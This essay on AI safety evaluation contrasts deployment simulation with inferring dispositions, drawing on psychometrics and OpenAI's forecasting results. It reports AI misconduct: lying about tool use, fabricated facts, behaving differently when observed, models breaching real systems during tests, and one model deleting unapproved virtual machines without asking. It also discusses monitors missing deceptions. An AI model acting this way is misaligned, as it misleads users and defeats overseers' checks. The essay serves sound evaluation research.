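# Realistic task replicas versus inferred dispositions in evaluating AI systems

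## Tests as samples of behaviour and tests as signs of a disposition

Companies that build AI systems test them for harmful behaviour before release. They use these tests, which they call safety evaluations, to predict what a system will do once large numbers of people use it. Evaluators can build replicas of the situations the system will meet and record what it does in them. Or they can infer a disposition, which is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way (AI papers often say "propensity"), and predict the system's conduct from that. They infer the disposition from indirect measures, meaning anything other than the behaviour itself, such as the system's answers to questions about itself or the pattern of activity inside its network.

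Psychologists who select people for jobs have argued over the same choice since the mid-twentieth century, and the terms "sample" and "sign" come from them.

### Samples and signs in psychology

An employer hiring a maintenance mechanic can give each applicant a gearbox to repair or a written test of mechanical comprehension. The repair is a *sample* of the work itself. The written score is a *sign*. Answering test questions isn't part of the job, but the score may indicate an ability that also shows in repairs.

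The American psychologist Florence Goodenough distinguished tests as samples from tests as signs in 1949. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) credited her in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, where they set out what evidence a test needs before anyone relies on it. They pointed out that a tester who only wants to predict a later outcome may have no interest in the test behaviour itself. An employer, for example, can use a test with wooden blocks without caring whether his workers can move blocks. With a work sample, the tester may care about the behaviour being tested, and he then has to define the whole range of relevant tasks and draw from it systematically. The case is harder when he accepts no single outcome as a full measure of the quality he is after. He then has to postulate a construct, such as a disposition, which is an attribute defined by saying that people who have it will, in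 situation X, act in manner Y with some stated probability.

In their worked example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. To claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the tester needs more evidence. Scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the person is (0.45 in the example) and with how badly the person thinks under painful electric shocks (0.55). They should not correlate with social class or career aims, which would suggest that the test picks up ambition. The extra evidence is useful because a counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in a situation for which nobody has computed a correlation. Knowing that someone is prone to anxiety gives the counsellor some basis for that forecast, which knowing only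 that they sweat after failing exams does not.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner saw no need to infer a hidden attribute from a test. In Chapter 13 of *Science and Human Behavior*, he treated a test as a convenient opportunity to observe some behaviour. A person's history and present surroundings cause their behaviour both in the test and outside it, so a prediction from one to the other is a prediction "from one effect to another".

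Paul Wernimont and John Campbell turned this into advice for employers in 1968. They criticised the habit of treating tests as "signs, or indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways" (quoted in Smith, 1991, *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*). They proposed looking for consistent behaviour instead, because they held that past performance is the best predictor of future performance. Under their proposal, an employer would search the applicant's record for specific examples of what the job requires and, if there were none, set a work sample or a simulation. Later writers added that a test should predict better the more closely its parts correspond to the parts of the job. Smith explains that a work sample requires a smaller inference from test performance to job performance. The evidence from people only partly supports this, since tests of general ability have sometimes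 predicted job performance about as well as work samples.

### The criterion and the validity coefficient

Psychologists call the later behaviour or performance they want to predict the criterion. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from SIOP, the professional society of work psychologists, lists absenteeism, staff turnover and job performance as common criteria. For an AI system, the natural criterion is how often it misbehaves in production traffic, meaning the real conversations and tasks it handles after release. To measure this for ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used another language model to label each reply, so their criterion is strictly what that model flags.

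The validity coefficient is the correlation, written *r*, between test scores and the criterion. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the scores carry no (linear) information about the outcome. Values near 0.3 are ordinary in personnel selection, and it helps to see how little and how much that is. Suppose that applicants for a sales job average 50 on a test, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10, and that they would average 100 sales a month, with a standard deviation of 20. An applicant who scores 60 stands one standard deviation above the average. With *r* = 0.3, her expected sales stand 0.3 standard deviations above the average:

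100 + 0.3 × 20 = 106.

People with her score will still vary around 106 with a standard deviation of about 19, barely less than the 20 for all applicants. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, about 60 in 100 people in the top half on the test will end up in the top half for sales, compared with 50 if the test were worthless. That improvement is useful to a firm that hires hundreds of people but nearly useless for judging any one of them.

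A correlation also doesn't measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. If every forecast were exactly half the true rate, *r* would be 1, but the developer would still release a model that misbehaves twice as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore report both a correlation and the factor by which each forecast misses.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

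A capability is what a system can do when the task calls for its best, while a disposition concerns what it usually does. Work psychologists similarly distinguish maximal from typical performance, and they have found that a question's wording can change which one a test measures. In a situational judgement test, the applicant reads a short description of a work situation and chooses among several courses of action. Lievens and Schäpers (2020), in *Situational Judgment Tests*, report that scores correlate more with general mental ability when the question is what one *should* do, and more with personality when it is what one *would* do.

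AI evaluators also distinguish the two. The conventional evaluations that Williams and colleagues used for comparison included SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, and AIME, a set of mathematics questions, which both measure capability. They also included a suite that measures a disposition, the propensity to scheme.

This distinction is independent of the one between samples and signs. The gearbox repair is a sample of a capability, while a count of how often an assistant misleads its users is a sample of a disposition. Most work samples for people measure capability, and Smith says their main purpose is to find out what a person can do. Experience with them therefore transfers imperfectly to AI safety, where the question is usually what a system tends to do. An applicant who makes a special effort under observation still shows the employer what he can do, but a model that behaved better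 under observation would invalidate a test meant to show how it usually behaves.

### One question tested both ways

Take an assistant with a web-search tool, and ask whether it will tell users that it ran a search when it ran none.

To build a replica, the evaluator collects requests that call for a search, such as a question about a museum's opening hours today, and gives the model a working search tool. She then compares each of the model's answers with the log of tool calls. She counts an answer as a false claim if it reports search results but the log contains no search. She uses the share of false claims to predict how often the model will make them after release, and she doesn't need a theory of why it makes them.

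With an indirect measure, the evaluator would not need to run any search tasks. She could ask the model about its honesty, which yields a self-report, or read its internal activity with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property such as deception. Her forecast then takes two steps, either of which can fail. She infers a disposition from the score (this model is honest), then uses that disposition to predict the model's conduct with a search tool. If both steps hold, she has also learned about conduct she never tested, because an honest model should not invent laboratory results either.

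Williams and colleagues measured something close to this example. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut them at a user's message and let the new model write the next reply, a method called deployment simulation. One of their categories, "lying about tools", is somewhat wider than false searches because it covers misstated tool outputs and invented results. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 198.2 cases per 100,000 replies, and they fixed the forecast before looking at the outcome. The measured rate was 206.8, or about one reply in 480. The previous model's rate had been 65.0, so the forecast had correctly predicted a roughly threefold rise. The method took a great many conversations, because at a rate of one in 480, an evaluator who replayed only 500 would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no cases.

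The forecast was much less accurate for a narrower category, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The measured rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues had copied the conversations faithfully but the environment less so, and they attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live product.

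The same data are hard to explain with a broad disposition of honesty. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tools tripled, but false claims to be working in the background fell from 16.0 to 8.3 per 100,000, and claims to first-hand experience of the physical world fell from 49.0 to 34.5. A single honesty score for each model could not have predicted both the rise and the falls. Users' requests and product settings also changed over the period, so the models may not account for all of the movement. A defender of dispositions can reply that the relevant disposition is narrower, such as a tendency to make false claims about tools, and Cronbach and Meehl's formula allows for this by including a "situation X". But a narrower disposition is less useful for predicting untested behaviour, and that prediction was the reason for inferring a disposition.

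### Between the questionnaire and the replay

Most tests fall somewhere between a questionnaire about character and a copy of real use. Psychologists describe a test's position on this scale by its fidelity. *Situational judgement tests for selection* (Corstjens, Lievens and Krumm, 2017) defines fidelity as how authentically a simulation reflects the job, both in what the person faces and in how the person responds. The table lists five tests for false search claims, from lowest to highest fidelity.

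| Test | What the model receives | What the evaluator records | What she still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trait questionnaire | A statement such as "I am an honest person" | A rating of agreement | A general trait exists and governs reports about searches |
| Question about one specific act | A question whether it would ever report a search that it had not run | A stated intention | Intention and conduct agree |
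| Situational judgement test | A described case: the search tool has failed and the user is waiting | A choice between courses of action | The choice carries over to a live tool |
| Hand-written scenario | An invented task, with a search tool that returns an error | Tool calls and the answer | Real tasks resemble the invented one, and the model does not treat it as a test |
| Replayed real conversation | A real user's conversation, cut at a request for a search | Tool calls and the answer | Future users and tools resemble past ones |

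*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reports on questionnaires given to 56 models and concludes that the resulting profiles are largely artifacts of the measurement. It leaves open whether models lack stable dispositions or have ones that questionnaires designed for people fail to detect.

Asking a model about a specific act is like a situational interview, where an employer asks applicants how they would behave in a given case. *Why Do Situational Interviews Predict Performance?* addresses an old doubt about whether the answers reveal what applicants intend or only that they know how they ought to behave. The same doubt applies when a model says it would never invent a search result.

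Situational judgement tests fall between samples and signs. In one item written for job applicants, co-workers quarrel over an unpleasant routine chore, and the applicant scores by choosing a rota. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, built such tests for AI models from personality questionnaires. They began with 260 statements such as "I am quick to express an opinion", kept the 155 they could turn into tendencies in giving advice, and generated 16 scenarios from each. Human checkers removed the faulty scenarios, leaving 2,262. In each scenario the model answers in its own words, and a second model classifies the answer as one of two opposed courses of action.

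Whether such a test is closer to a sample or a sign depends on the behaviour it is meant to predict. For a person, ticking "rota" on a form is very different from settling a quarrel. But writing advice to someone with a dilemma is a chatbot's ordinary job, so the scenarios of Taubenfeld and colleagues are close to replicas when they are used to predict a model's advice. They are only indirect signs of what the same model does with a search tool.

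### One result, two readings

Cronbach and Meehl argued that the difference between a sample and a sign lies in the investigator's orientation, not in the procedure. The history of situational judgement tests supports this. Lievens and Schäpers describe an older view of these tests as cheap simulations of the job and a newer view of them as measures of personality, though the items can be the same. They also describe an experiment in which researchers gave a video-based leadership test with and without its descriptions of the situations. For between 47 and 88 per cent of the items, depending on the statistical correction, removing the descriptions made no significant difference to people's scores. People seem to have answered those items from a general idea of good conduct, so the items were working as signs even though the test looked like a sample.

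High-fidelity tests can also be read as either samples or signs. Some universities select students by giving them a small part of the actual course and an exam on it. *Admission testing for higher education* notes that researchers often assume scores on such samples reflect the same mental abilities and traits that conventional tests try to measure separately. A low-fidelity test such as a questionnaire can likewise serve as a sample. If the criterion is what a chatbot tells users about its own character, its questionnaire answers are examples of that behaviour.

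An evaluator who treats a test as a sample of behaviour only counts the false search reports. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues for also treating a model's errors as evidence of what produces them. A model may fabricate a statement because it keeps poor track of its sources, because it is too strongly inclined to be helpful, or because it fails to distinguish a plausible continuation from a justified belief. These explanations lead to different predictions. When the user says that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, false reports should become rarer if the cause is the inclination to be helpful, but change little if the cause is poor source tracking.

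The two readings therefore need different evidence. To treat the forecast of 198.2 per 100,000 as a sample, an evaluator has to show that the replayed conversations and tools match those the model will meet. The calculator forecast failed on this point. Reading the figure as a sign of dishonesty requires evidence that the model also misleads people when no tools are involved. The evaluator also has to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a search tool that returns garbled results.

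## The case for testing on realistic replicas

The case for replicas starts from the claim that a system's behaviour depends on its situation. A close copy keeps the features that affect behaviour, even when nobody knows which ones they are. Evaluators can then use the rate of misbehaviour in the copy to forecast the rate after release, with little further inference.

### Why copy the situation

Small changes in a situation change how models behave. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrote test prompts to look more like real use. Refusals rose by about 13 per cent, and deception by one model, Claude 4.1 Opus, fell by 29 per cent. Behaviour also varies in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates week by week and found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's period of service than it changed from one model to the next. In the categories that moved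 furthest, the change of model mattered more. Changes in users' requests may not explain all of the variation within a model's period of service, because OpenAI also adjusted ChatGPT during those periods. Its adjustments included changes to the standing instructions that precede each conversation, which are also part of the model's situation.

An evaluator who writes her own test has to guess which features of real use matter and how often each one occurs. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. On this set, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content in 16.9 per cent of cases and disallowed sexual content in 6.7 per cent. In live traffic, however, sexual content was more common than violent content, at 110.2 versus 13.7 per 100,000 replies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes correcting such scores by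 weighting each failure rate by how common the situation is in real use. A random sample of real conversations doesn't need this correction, because each situation already appears in it roughly as often as in real use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that scores on standard tests do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. It cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers to real users. Purpose-built tests can also exaggerate the difference between two models. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a trap built to resemble a past security incident, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4 per cent for Sol to zero for Astra. In more realistic work settings, Astra's rate was still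 between a third and a half of Sol's.

Testing on a replica also produces a forecast in the same unit as the outcome it predicts, so the evaluator can check the forecast once the model is deployed. In a forum post about their study, Williams and colleagues wrote that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses".

### How deployment simulation works

Their study of deployment simulation is the best evidence for this argument so far. It covers four OpenAI releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The method has five steps:

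1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, Y. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the candidate model, X, write the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the grader (a language model that labels replies), and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
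5. After release, run the same grader on X's live conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues write r(X→Y) for the rate of a given misbehaviour when X answers conversations that users had with Y. The arrow runs from the model that writes the reply to the model that supplied the conversation. They write r(X) for the rate in X's own live traffic. The forecast is then simply

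r(X) ≈ r(X→Y).

In the earlier example of lying about tools, r(5.4→5.2) was 198.2 per 100,000 and r(5.4) was 206.8.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, hate, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern the model's honesty about its own work. Under "fabricated facts", for instance, the grader looks for replies that present something as true when the model's reasoning indicates it is not. "Confirmation hacking" means asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. One category records only whether the model mentions in its reasoning that it is being evaluated.

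### The forecasts it had to beat

A costly forecast is worth making only if it beats cheap ones, and Williams and colleagues chose two for comparison. The previous-rate baseline assumes that each misbehaviour will be exactly as common with the new model as with the last one. The other baseline uses the challenging prompts, which cover nine of the content categories. Because failure rates on hard prompts are far higher than those in live traffic, they had to convert them. For each category they fitted a line to the results of three earlier models,

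log(live rate) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β,

and read off the value for GPT-5.4. Three points are few for fitting a line, so the converted rates are rough.

The researchers registered three hypotheses before seeing any outcomes for GPT-5.4. Two were that simulation would beat each of the baselines, and the third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. They based that threshold on the sample size. Among roughly 700,000 live conversations, a misbehaviour at that rate should turn up about 20 times, and the chance of seeing it fewer than 10 times is about 1 in 200. Their audit, which they assumed would notice anything that occurred at least 10 times, found no new kind of misbehaviour.

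To compare forecasts, they scored each one by how surprising it made the outcome. If the forecast is p and the grader flags K of N replies, the score is

−[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. On average, a forecaster does best under this rule by stating the true rate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Even knowing only whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common helps in deciding whether to release a model. The comparison between simulation and challenging prompts covers nine categories of misbehaviour over three changes of model, or 27 cases. Of the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 per cent) and challenging prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Simulation's lead is smaller when all 27 cases are counted, with 20 correct predictions against 16. Across all 20 categories, simulation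 was right for 84 per cent of changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were for extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, while the live rate changed by factors of 17.9, 2.5 and 5.6. This is a defect in the test, since it can't rank models that all pass. Without those three cases, the replicas score 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 of 10, which is too little data to show much of an advantage on other topics. The 1.5 threshold also depends on hindsight, because a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

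Forecasting the rate is harder than forecasting its direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. The table gives nine of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
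|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

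Simulation did not predict better than assuming that nothing would change. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would conventionally count as support). Three categories largely decided this result. Simulation gained from forecasting the jump in lying about tools, lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts, and lost further on calculator hacking. The other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. The scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviours, so the fivefold rise in extremism barely affected the average, although a developer might care about it more than about concealed uncertainty.

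The simulation's estimate was closer to the true rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute the weaker results in stable categories to a constant bias in their simulation. If the simulation always gives half the true rate for some category, the old rate will be more accurate whenever the true rate stays the same.

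Simulation scored better than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories, and the average difference was just significant (p = 0.047), but the history of that figure calls for caution. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and these did not significantly beat either baseline (p = 0.64 against the old rates and 0.13 against the prompts). They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006). The team later found and corrected two errors in the baselines, both of which had favoured simulation. One was a miscopied rate for fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7. The team says the final comparison with the prompts should not count as confirmatory.

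### What the correlation of 0.91 measures

Over 60 pairs of category and release (20 categories, three releases), forecast and observed rates correlate at *r* = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation measures how well simulation ranks different misbehaviours, nearly all of which keep roughly the same rank from one model to the next. Both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for example, concealed uncertainty in about 245 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in fewer than 5. A forecast that only reproduces this order will correlate highly with the observed rates. The 0.91 is therefore not comparable to the validity coefficients near 0.3 that are ordinary in personnel selection, which measure how well a test ranks different people on one outcome.

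This explanation is an inference, but the published rates for GPT-5.4 allow a check. Across the 20 categories, the simulation forecasts correlate at about 0.88 with the observed rates on the log scale. The old GPT-5.2 rates, which contain no information about GPT-5.4 at all, correlate at about 0.87. (Williams and colleagues do not report these two correlations, which follow from their table of rates.)

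The correlation between forecast and actual changes is more informative, because it shows whether the misbehaviours with the largest forecast rise also had the largest actual rise. Calculated from the same table, it is about 0.4, or about 0.7 without calculator hacking. Both correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the forecast and actual changes start from the same old rate and so share any error in it. They are also not validity coefficients in the psychologists' sense, which would require forecasts and outcomes for many different models.

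### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the test environment differs from the live product. Once GPT-5.4 was in service, Williams and colleagues could separate the two. They let GPT-5.4 answer conversations that users had really had with GPT-5.4, which gives r(5.4→5.4). Any gap between that rate and the live rate must come from the environment (or from chance), since the model and the mix of conversations are the same. The whole error is then the product of two ratios:

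r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)].

The first bracket is the environment error, and the second is the error from using an older model's conversations. The two can partly cancel, for example when one doubles the rate and the other halves it.

The largest errors came mainly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is good news for the method, because developers can improve a test environment but can't know what users will ask next year. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from the live product, and reports that it has since fixed this.

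Calculator hacking shows both a strength and a weakness of the method. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and hardly anyone writing tests by hand would have thought to look for it. When the team later ran its automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the audit detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to the team. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it more than tripled.

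OpenAI has since changed how it uses the forecasts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still described the method as experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol will differ from GPT-5.5, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares the results of two simulations, r(5.6→5.5) and r(5.5→5.5). If simulation halves a rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. The comparison fails only when the distortion differs between the models, as it might if one uses tools more.

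OpenAI used this method to forecast that Sol would produce about 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent finished work about 30 per cent less often. It used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance. The median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct, and several errors for conduct were too large to be noise. The simulation contained no calculator hacking, but given the earlier miss in that category, this is weak reassurance until live traffic confirms it.

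### Simulated tools and the danger of live ones

Tools are a greater problem for agents, systems that carry out long tasks by calling tools one after another. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls in a session, and each can depend on files, servers and network services that have changed since. Reconstructing all of this exactly is often impractical. The evaluator could instead connect the candidate model to the real systems, but the model might then leak real data or delete real files while being tested for that behavior.

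In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests. A model can do real harm even if it believes it is in a simulation. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had warned of earlier incidents involving models from developers other than OpenAI. Those models had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, and had then acted outside their permitted scope in the real world.

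OpenAI's workaround is to have a second language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original session, so that a repeated call got the original answer. It also had the code as it stood at the time and could run commands on it. It could search a database of past tool calls and their responses, and it had read-only access to network services.

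To measure realism, the team showed a GPT-5.4 judge the real ending of a session next to a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending in 11.6 per cent of cases with no aids and 49.5 per cent with all four, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The team had refined the instructions for both simulator and judge over eight rounds. The result may not hold against a stronger judge. In the GPT-5.6 tests, the judge, Sol, chose the simulated ending 42 per cent of the time.

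Simulated sessions can look real to a judge and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so the rates need to be checked separately. When GPT-5.4 redid sessions from its own live use with simulated tools, OpenAI found that its rates of misaligned behaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation indicated that the model would more often take actions that a user would not expect and strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw a rise of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of Sol. This is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents. However, it covers only use inside OpenAI, and some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the older model's sessions. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a further simulation on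 more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

One incident from that monitoring shows why a simulator has to reproduce tool failures. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When its search for the names given failed, Sol chose three others without asking and forced the clean-up through, possibly destroying unsaved work. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulator whose tools always work would make the model look safer than it is. They therefore let the simulator copy failures from the original session. This helps less when the new model takes a different route from the old one, because the original session then has no matching call to copy.

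### Testing without the developer's data

All of this depends on recent private conversations that only the developer has. To see what an outsider could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

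Forecasts based on WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. That is surprisingly good, given that the conversations were two to three years old and involved much weaker models. The drop in accuracy also supports the argument for replicas in a way that the headline results do not, because the forecasts got worse as the copy became less faithful. Because WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations, it may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well.

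An outside auditor also usually can't read a model's full written reasoning, which the graders used for the categories of misaligned conduct. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The outsider's position is worse for agents, because public records of agent sessions don't include the users' computers and files. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) replays such records to study whether models can tell tests from real use, and its replays run without working tools for this reason.

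### Objections to the evidence

OpenAI tested its own method on its own products, with data that nobody else can inspect. It partly addressed this concern by registering its forecasts and publishing corrections, one of which turned an encouraging comparison with the old rates into a null result. It has been less regular in publishing the scorecards it promised. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation too much in the meantime. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only ChatGPT release in these documents for which anyone has compared forecasts made without knowing the outcome with what happened. The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were reconstructed afterwards.

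The traffic also excluded business accounts, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, everything that reached the models through other companies' software, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The forecasts and the outcomes both came from this filtered traffic, so their agreement is weak evidence about the rest. People who plan to misuse a model might well prefer the excluded channels. Even with a good sample, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

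Each simulation covers a single reply, whereas in a real conversation the user reacts and the exchange continues. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) offers a way to study the question for coding agents by replaying recorded sessions with a simulated user whose aims and objections come from the real user. In its tests, this simulator was better than the alternatives at distinguishing agents that avoided actions the real user had objected to from agents that repeated them.

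The graders' dependence on written reasoning may be the most serious weakness. For several categories, the grader can tell a deception from an honest mistake only if the model's reasoning is legible and complete. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing forecasts with live traffic would not necessarily expose the problem, because the same grader labels both the simulated and the live replies. If it misses half of the deceptions in each, the forecast will still match the outcome. A good match shows that the simulation resembles live use as the grader measures it. To learn how much misbehaviour the grader misses, the developer needs separate checks, such as human review of a sample of replies that the grader passed as harmless.

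No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison of forecasts with rates measured after release. In related work, *LURE* replays realistic agent sessions and adds a test request at the end so that models are less likely to recognise the test, but it does not forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. Outsiders can make such forecasts with WildChat, but to check them they would still need the developer's live traffic, or at least the rates the developer measures in it.

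## The case for inferring dispositions

Deployment simulation forecasts how a model will behave in conversations like those its developer has already collected. People who prefer to infer dispositions are more concerned with situations that nobody has replicated. They argue that no set of replicas can cover every future use, and that a single well-measured tendency supports predictions about many situations, including new ones. They also want to know what causes failures, which counting failures doesn't show.

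### What replicas leave out

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that a deployed system is very likely to meet combinations of demands that nobody tested, because organisations have limited time for testing and real jobs combine demands in ways that tests don't. They use the high jump as an analogy. If we know only that an athlete has cleared 85 per cent of her attempts, we can't predict much without knowing how high the bar was. But if we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three, even if she has never tried it.

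Knowing an AI system's tendencies can help a developer predict its behavior in a new setting. Suppose a company connects an assistant to its payroll system for the first time, so there are no earlier payroll conversations to replay. If the developer has good evidence that the assistant hides its mistakes whenever admitting them would mean failing the task, she can expect hidden payroll errors and add a check before the first one happens.

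Knowing the cause of failures also makes them easier to manage. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system whose failures follow from identifiable features of the task is easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. Managers can pass the weaker system's difficult cases to people, but with the more accurate one they have to review everything or accept a risk they don't understand. Similarly, the measured rate of lying about tools shows the size of the problem, but not which replies to check.

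Replicas also depend on a criterion, and Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a criterion is always more trustworthy than the test. In one example, a researcher checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. That observation is no better a guide to the trait than the test. The automated graders in deployment simulation are fallible too, so an evaluator might learn more by checking whether several indicators agree.

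### How an unobserved trait earns belief

One worry is that researchers could use a hidden tendency to explain anything. Cronbach and Meehl answered it with the nomological network, a system of laws that connect a trait to observable facts and to other traits. At least some of the laws must involve observations, and researchers must state the laws clearly enough that others can accept or reject them. The laws give the trait its meaning, and researchers learn more about it by adding laws or making existing ones more precise.

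Suppose an evaluator thinks models have a tendency to conceal failures and has an internal measure of it. She might predict that models with high scores will more often report failed software tests as passed, especially when the user has threatened to replace them. She might also predict that training a model to admit errors will lower its score, and that asking it to write fiction will not raise it. Each confirmed prediction supports both the measure and the idea of the trait. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the internal measure, the measure it was compared with, or the idea of the trait. Cronbach and Meehl gave researchers some freedom to decide what to revise, but not to keep the claim if negative results recur. Even after many successful predictions, the trait is still a useful assumption that researchers have not proved correct.

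A measure can eventually become more trustworthy than the observations that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl gave the thermometer as an example. People first judged heat by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer partly because its readings roughly matched what they felt. It also gave different observers the same reading, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same temperature each time. Kinetic theory later explained why mercury expands with heat. Today, if a thermometer reading conflicts with how hot something feels, we trust the thermometer. Researchers who study models' internal activity could similarly hope to start with responses that people have labelled honest or deceptive and develop a measure that is more trustworthy than the labels.

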